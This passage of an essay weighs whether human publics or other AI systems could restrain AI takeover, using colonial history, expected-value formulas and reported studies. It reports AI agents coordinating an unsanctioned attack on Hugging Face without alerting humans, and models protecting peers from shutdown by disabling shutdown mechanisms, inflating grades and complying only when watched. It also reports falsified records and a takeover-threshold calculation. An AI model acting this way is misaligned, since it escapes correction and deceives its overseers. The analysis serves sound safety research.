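In the incentive condition from the start of this history, *p* × *q* × *L* > *B*, the actor's loss if the public acts, *L*, falls as machines take over human work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system would gain 100 (*B*) by flooding an inhabited valley for a power station. There is an 80 per cent chance that the news gets out (*p*), and then a 50 per cent chance that people respond with strikes and cancelled contracts (*q*). While people do most of the work the system relies on, it would lose 400 (*L*) from that response. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 × 400, or 160, so it leaves the valley alone. Once machines do most of the work, the system might lose only 80 from the same response, and the expected loss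 drops to 32, which is less than it would gain from the flooding.

Better campaigning cannot fix this, because even if the news were certain to get out and people were certain to act, the system would lose 80 and gain 100. Since *p* and *q* cannot exceed 1, no campaign can deter an actor once *L* is smaller than *B*. *p* and *q* could also fall if automated policing made protest harder or AI systems controlled what people read. But *L* stays high as long as people can actually shut the system down, whatever happens to their jobs.

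Norway is an obvious exception to the oil-state comparison, since it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Institutions may therefore outlast the conditions that produced them, though Norwegians still work, pay taxes and staff their own army. A more serious problem for the argument is that rulers who depend on people's labour may still treat them badly. Leopold's companies depended entirely on Congolese labour and obtained it by taking hostages. Bülow wanted the Herero spared partly because the colony needed workers, and the army then put them in camps where nearly half the prisoners died. People were better protected when rulers needed their consent, and AI systems might stop needing human consent well before they stopped needing human labour.

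### Bargaining instead of taking

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks people who reason this way are too quick to infer violence from differing aims. He expects AI abilities to grow gradually, so there would be a long period when AI systems are powerful but still have to live alongside humans and each other. During that time, compromise would usually serve them better than theft. A system that cared only about making paperclips could buy wire and rent a factory. If it stole them, it might be shut down and make no more paperclips. Barnett draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that wars between rational parties come from failures of bargaining, since fighting destroys things they could have divided.

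Barnett also thinks AI systems would want secure property rights for themselves. If they seized what humans owned, each would have to worry that its own property might be taken next. He compares humans to retired people, whose labour is no longer worth much but whose pensions society does not seize.

The settler colonies are a difficult case for this argument, because settlers valued property law highly and enforced it among themselves while taking land from people it did not protect. AI systems could do the same if they could easily tell human claims from their own. Barnett could fairly answer that Aboriginal people never controlled the settlers' courts, whereas humans would write the first laws that AI systems lived under. Māori got better terms than Aboriginal Australians largely because they could make conquest difficult, which suggests that bargaining works while the weaker side still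 has something to bargain with.

Barnett's critics also object that a bargain may amount to extortion. A system could offer to spare people in return for most of what they own, and the terms would worsen each year as people had less to offer. Barnett accepts that some extortion is possible but expects the economy to grow so much that people would still be better off than if AI had never existed. He worries more about wars between AI systems, in which humans could suffer as bystanders.

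Some of these claims can be checked as AI spreads. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. If it stayed there for years after AI could do most jobs, that would support Barnett's claim that there will be a long period of mutual dependence. So would experiments in which AI systems kept agreements with people against their own interests, even when they could have broken them undetected. Evidence that AI systems honoured deals with one another but not with people would count against his claim.

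### If takeover is difficult

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that classic arguments for AI takeover mostly assume the systems could take over very easily and by many routes. If they couldn't, they would have to weigh what they would lose by failing against what they could get by behaving.

Roughly, a system has reason to attempt a takeover when

*P* × *S* + (1 − *P*) × *F* > *A*,

where *P* is its chance of success, *S* and *F* are what success and failure are worth to it, and *A* is the value of its best peaceful alternative. With invented values of 100 for success, 0 for failure and 60 for the alternative, it needs a better than 60 per cent chance. If failure would leave it worse off by 50, the threshold rises to about 73 per cent. If people instead offered it a peaceful arrangement worth 80, it would need more than 80 per cent.

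Even if no AI system cares what the public thinks, voters can press governments to pay for monitoring and secure computers, which lower *P*. The restraint would then come more from those defences than from public disapproval. It would also work better against an attempt to seize everything than against small harms, which a system might think nobody would punish. Carlsmith is more hopeful about preventing a takeover by one system than a takeover by several that coordinate, and the latter is the danger in a multipolar scenario.

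Tests in which capable systems repeatedly failed to get past defences would support his view, particularly if outsiders ran them. OpenAI's exercise provides mixed evidence. The agents found several ways out, but the company says none was both easy and hidden.

### Scruples acquired in training

Both these replies depend on humans keeping some power. A system unwilling to kill people would refrain even if they had no power over it. This is March and Olsen's logic of appropriateness, and developers try to instil something like it in training. A misaligned system might pursue an aim its makers would reject and still refuse to kill anyone for it, just as a colonist might want land and refuse to join a massacre.

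People often get around a rule by redefining what it covers. Officers of Queensland's Native Police called killing "dispersal". Researchers worry that an AI system with a rule against killing might likewise find a way to kill that it did not count as killing, or build another system without the rule. Barnett's critics argue that human societies work because nearly everyone cares what people they respect think of them, and that we cannot assume AI systems will share this trait. Barnett thinks that people learn much of this behaviour because it works, and that AI systems would learn it for the same reason. If he is right, the behaviour might disappear once it stopped working.

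Existing experiments give some reason for concern. IANS reports that some advanced agents in simulations acted deceptively or harmfully when they faced conflicting objectives or possible replacement, though this does not establish that deployed systems routinely do so. Good behaviour in a test is also weak evidence of conviction, because a system that expects to be watched has a selfish reason to behave. The most convincing result would be a system that turned down a large gain when it had good reason to think nobody would ever find out, and did so again in situations unlike those in its training.

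## Whether other AI systems could act as a restraining public

AI systems that no longer needed people might still need one another. A system that ran power stations could depend on a second system for turbines and a third for transport. If those two objected to how it treated humans and could refuse to supply it, they would have the kind of power over it that a home public had over a colonial ministry. These suppliers might be copies of the offending system, collaborators built by another company, or rivals.

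Other AI systems would protect people from an offending system only if some of them cared what happened to humans, or at least gained by acting as if they did. Those systems would also have to find out what the offender was doing and be able to withhold something it needed, such as computing power, spare parts or network access. British chapel congregations met all three conditions over slavery in the 1830s, because they cared, missionaries kept them informed and government ministers needed their votes. AI systems might find it harder to meet them all at once. Copies of the offender might not object even if they saw everything it did, and a rival that did object might see very little and supply nothing to it.

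### How many would have to object

Suppose the same system, which would gain 100 by flooding an inhabited valley, now relies on many AI collaborators instead of people. As before, the invented odds are an 80 per cent chance that the collaborators learn of the plan and then a 50 per cent chance that those who object stop working for the system. It would lose 1,000 if every collaborator stopped, and proportionately less if only some did. The expected loss is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 400, multiplied by the share who object.

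| Share who object | Expected loss | Expected loss if it can replace a fifth of its collaborators |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 0 |
| 25% | 100 | 20 |
| 40% | 160 | 80 |
| 50% | 200 | 120 |

The system has a reason to leave the valley alone once more than a quarter of its collaborators object. If it can replace a fifth of them without loss, more than 45 per cent must object. Replacement is probably easier for AI systems than it was for colonial governments, because a developer can copy a willing worker in minutes. But a few objectors could be enough if they controlled something nobody else could supply, such as the only factory making a certain chip.

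### Why copies may not disagree

The example assumes that collaborators decide independently. Suppose each has a 30 per cent chance of objecting. Among 1,000 independent systems, about 300 will object, and the expected loss of 120 is enough to deter the offender from flooding the valley. But if all 1,000 are copies of one model and think alike, either all of them will object or none will. An outsider would still put the expected loss at 120, but the offender is a copy too. Since it is willing to flood the valley, it can infer that the others are also willing, so it expects to lose nothing.

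If training gave a model a firm scruple against killing people, every copy would have it and there would be no offender to restrain. Copying makes the result more extreme, whether good or bad, and removes the chance that a well-meaning minority will make up for a bad majority.

In practice, copies are not quite identical, since they have different instructions and have read different things. A copy told to audit a project might object to something that a copy told to finish it would do. But discussion among copies may reduce these differences. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna) found that when copies of one model debated a problem without guidance, they tended to agree with each other and amplify their mistakes. On hard problems, they often did worse than a single copy alone. The experiment concerned errors of reasoning, but copies might come to agree on a harmful plan in much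 the same way.

### What the agents did at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the nearest thing to a real test. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises, and each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of those joined the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research studied about 1,300 records of what agents did and the reasoning they wrote down. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, so this was close to a population of copies.

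Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to complete as instructed, which the designers had not intended. The agents wanted to fool the program they thought would grade them, and most joined the attack hoping to learn how that program worked.

About 500 agents did not join the attack, but they should not all be counted as objectors, because agents started and finished at different times. A better measure is the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent of which quickly joined. Nobody has shown that the rest, less than a tenth of the group, stayed out on principle. Even if they did, they had no leverage, since hundreds of other agents could do the same work.

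The investigators describe a few agents whose scruples made a difference:

- One agent judged that another was doing something malicious and decided to have no part in it.
- One kept using stolen credentials but held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, because of the ethical risks.
- One asked the others for consent before emailing the owner of some data to request access. Another agent vetoed the email as a form of manipulation, and the first agent obeyed.

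The veto is the clearest case of one agent's ethical objection changing what another did. The agent that objected had probably joined the attack too. There may have been other refusals, since the investigators checked only 10 to 30 records for whether agents understood that nobody had intended what they were doing. But they concluded that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did, even though many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that the task was impossible and added, "peers doing it. We should continue."

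No agent alerted a human. A search of all the records found only three to six that considered it. Some of these thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one. Some posted their worries on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority. The attack faded on 12 July, when many agents stopped running for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

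The agents influenced one another, but mostly in favour of the shared project. They urged others to try experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing the test, and some agreed for the good of the group. They also had agreed words for telling each other to wait or stop, but used them mainly to avoid spoiling each other's work. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. The agents on the message board resembled the British public of 1900 more than the congregations of 1833, because they cared about each other's approval and most of them approved of the attack.

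This discouraging evidence comes from only one incident. The agents broke into a company's computers without physically hurting anyone, and a model might object much more strongly to killing. An OpenAI researcher also pointed out that training had taught agents to collaborate in some situations, which may explain why they treated each other's requests as instructions. Almost all of them had the same goal, so we can learn little from the incident about systems with conflicting goals.

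### Sympathy for other models

A public can also side with the offender, as much of Britain did with Governor Eyre. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at Berkeley, suggests that AI systems might do this for one another. The researchers gave a model a routine job at a fictional company, such as grading another model's work or clearing out a server. If the model did the job honestly, the company would shut down or delete the other model. Nobody asked the model to protect its peer. The researchers told it only how the two had got on in past games, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

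All eight models in the study, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude, GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek, sometimes protected the peer. They inflated grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism, saved the peer's files, or followed the rules only when they thought they were being watched. They did this most for peers that had cooperated with them, in up to 99 per cent of trials for some combinations of model and task. They also did it for peers they identified as uncooperative. Claude models sometimes refused the job and said the shutdown was unethical.

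The scenarios were artificial, and models may behave differently when they suspect a test. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* describes later experiments in which some agents discovered that the files they were handling were fake. The researchers noticed no major change in behaviour, but there were only 16 such cases. The standard instructions also told models that they should keep working and did not need permission, which may have encouraged them to overstep. However, Song pointed out in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting the peer.

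An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models and mostly found the same pattern. It could not confirm the size of the effect, and its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. It also changed the story for four models so that a low score would get a human employee fired instead of an AI agent shut down. The models bent the rules about as much for the human as for the AI.

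That result makes the study less alarming as evidence of loyalty among machines. The models seem to have been reluctant to hurt whoever they were judging, and a restraining public needs that kind of feeling. But the same reluctance could also protect an offender. If one system were harming people and another had to decide whether to report it, the second would be judging a colleague, while the victims might be strangers. Fortune (2026) reports the researchers' warning that agents may become reluctant to flag each other's failures or recommend shutting each other down.

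These experiments don't show what a model would do if it discovered that another agent was hurting people. Anthropic reported slightly more relevant evidence in 2025. In test scenarios where users were doing something seriously wrong and Claude Opus 4 had been told to take initiative, it sometimes locked them out of systems or emailed journalists and the police. The wrongdoers were humans, but the model contacted outsiders without anyone asking it to.

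The other example comes from the Hugging Face investigation. The material was far too much for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to search it, including the records of other GPT-5.6 Sol agents. It found a great deal of misconduct, and they could not have done the investigation in the time available without it. But it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It described one plainly malicious and deceptive act without clearly calling it either. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them elsewhere, though they found no specific case of it lying.

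So a model may inform on other models when humans ask it to and check its work, even if it would not do so unprompted. The agents at Hugging Face had no obvious address to write to. An experiment could give agents an address, have some members of a group harm people in a simulation, and compare how often copies and outsiders report it. If outsiders reported much more often, that would be a good reason to have one company's models watch another's.

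### Allies against humans, or informers

AI systems with different aims could still all want to stop humans from switching them off. They might cooperate until humans could no longer do so, then divide up what humans had owned. Similarly, at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, colonial powers competing for Africa agreed on rules for claiming its coast, and no African ruler took part.

Members of such an alliance would have to trust each other not to betray the plan to humans, or turn on their partners once it had succeeded. AI systems can organise quickly. Within days, hundreds of agents at Hugging Face had divided up work among themselves and invented a way to prove who had sent a message. But they were nearly all copies of one model trying to pass the same kind of test. Systems with different goals, such as gaining computing power and running factories, would have more to disagree about.

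Rivalry between AI systems could help humans. Britain exposed Leopold's rule in the Congo partly because it was a rival power, and an AI system might likewise reveal what a competitor was doing in the hope that humans would give it the competitor's contracts or computers. It would do this only while humans had something it wanted, which might not be for long. The competitor could also offer it something in return for silence, much as Britain said less about the French Congo because it needed France's friendship.

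Humans would also have to decide whether to believe the informer. British reports on the Congo convinced few Belgians until Leopold's own commissioners confirmed them, and AI evidence could be even harder to trust. Wijk and colleagues examined records and found that agents had falsified small parts of at least 7 per cent of them, though the cases they found were all small tests. A rival's accusation would therefore be most useful to people who could still check the logs or inspect the site for themselves.

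If developers could reward AI systems for accurate reports on one another, a system planning to conspire might be less sure that its partners would keep the plan secret. This is probably the most practical use of rivalry, but developers would have to set it up while humans still controlled the rewards.

### Whether a little goodwill would be enough

A more optimistic argument does not require AI systems to fear anyone. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that an AI which cared about humans even very slightly might spare them, because it would lose so little by doing so. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a system that could build in space might leave the planet alone and give up only a tiny part of what it could have.

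Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, replied in 2024 that we have no reason to expect an AI to spare humans just because doing so would take a tiny fraction of its resources. The same fraction of a billionaire's fortune is about $77, and billionaires do not give $77 to everyone who asks. He is right that an AI could easily spare humans and still not want to. But Christiano's argument is about an AI that does want to a little, so they disagree mainly about whether training would leave an AI with any concern for humans. The experiments with human and AI colleagues are weak evidence that today's models have something like this concern, or at least act as if they do.

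Even an AI system with real goodwill might not save people, because sparing them could put it at a disadvantage at first. While it was still competing with other systems, it would want the nearest land and power stations, and a delay might make it lose. Australia had plenty of land, but settlers wanted the well-watered parts, where many Aboriginal people lived. A system with goodwill might also do very little for people. Aboriginal people were removed from Van Diemen's Land to a small island, supposedly for their protection, and most of them died there. An AI with a slight wish to preserve humanity might be satisfied with a few thousand people in a reserve, or with something it counted as human and we did not.

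Having several AI systems could make goodwill toward humans more effective, because it would raise the chance that at least one system cared about them. That system could pay the others to leave humans alone, much as Parliament paid the slave owners. If sparing humans really required few resources, a system with a small share of the world's total could pay the others enough to do so. But the others would soon learn that this system would pay to prevent harm to humans, and they might threaten harm in order to be paid. Christiano's argument therefore works best where systems can make binding agreements and punish extortion.

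### Cruelty

If a powerful system could spare humanity with a tiny part of its resources, it could also use a tiny part to torment people, so anyone who relies on a little goodwill has to consider a little malice as well. Toqué and Gaud, the two officials in the French Congo, gained nothing by killing their prisoner. They had power over him and little reason to expect punishment.

An AI system would not necessarily have such impulses, because it may lack the fear, concern for status and desire for revenge that lead people to cruelty. But models learn from human writing, including its cruel parts, and training can accidentally bring these out. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions and said that AI should enslave humans, though nobody had trained it to say these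 things. The researchers do not claim that the model would have acted on what it said.

Greed, indifference and disease caused most deaths in the colonies, though deliberate cruelty added to the total, and the same might be true of harm by AI. Other systems would still find cruelty harder to restrain by bargaining. A system that floods a valley for electricity should accept a better site elsewhere, but one that wants people to suffer would have no reason to, so the others would have to cut off its power or fight it.
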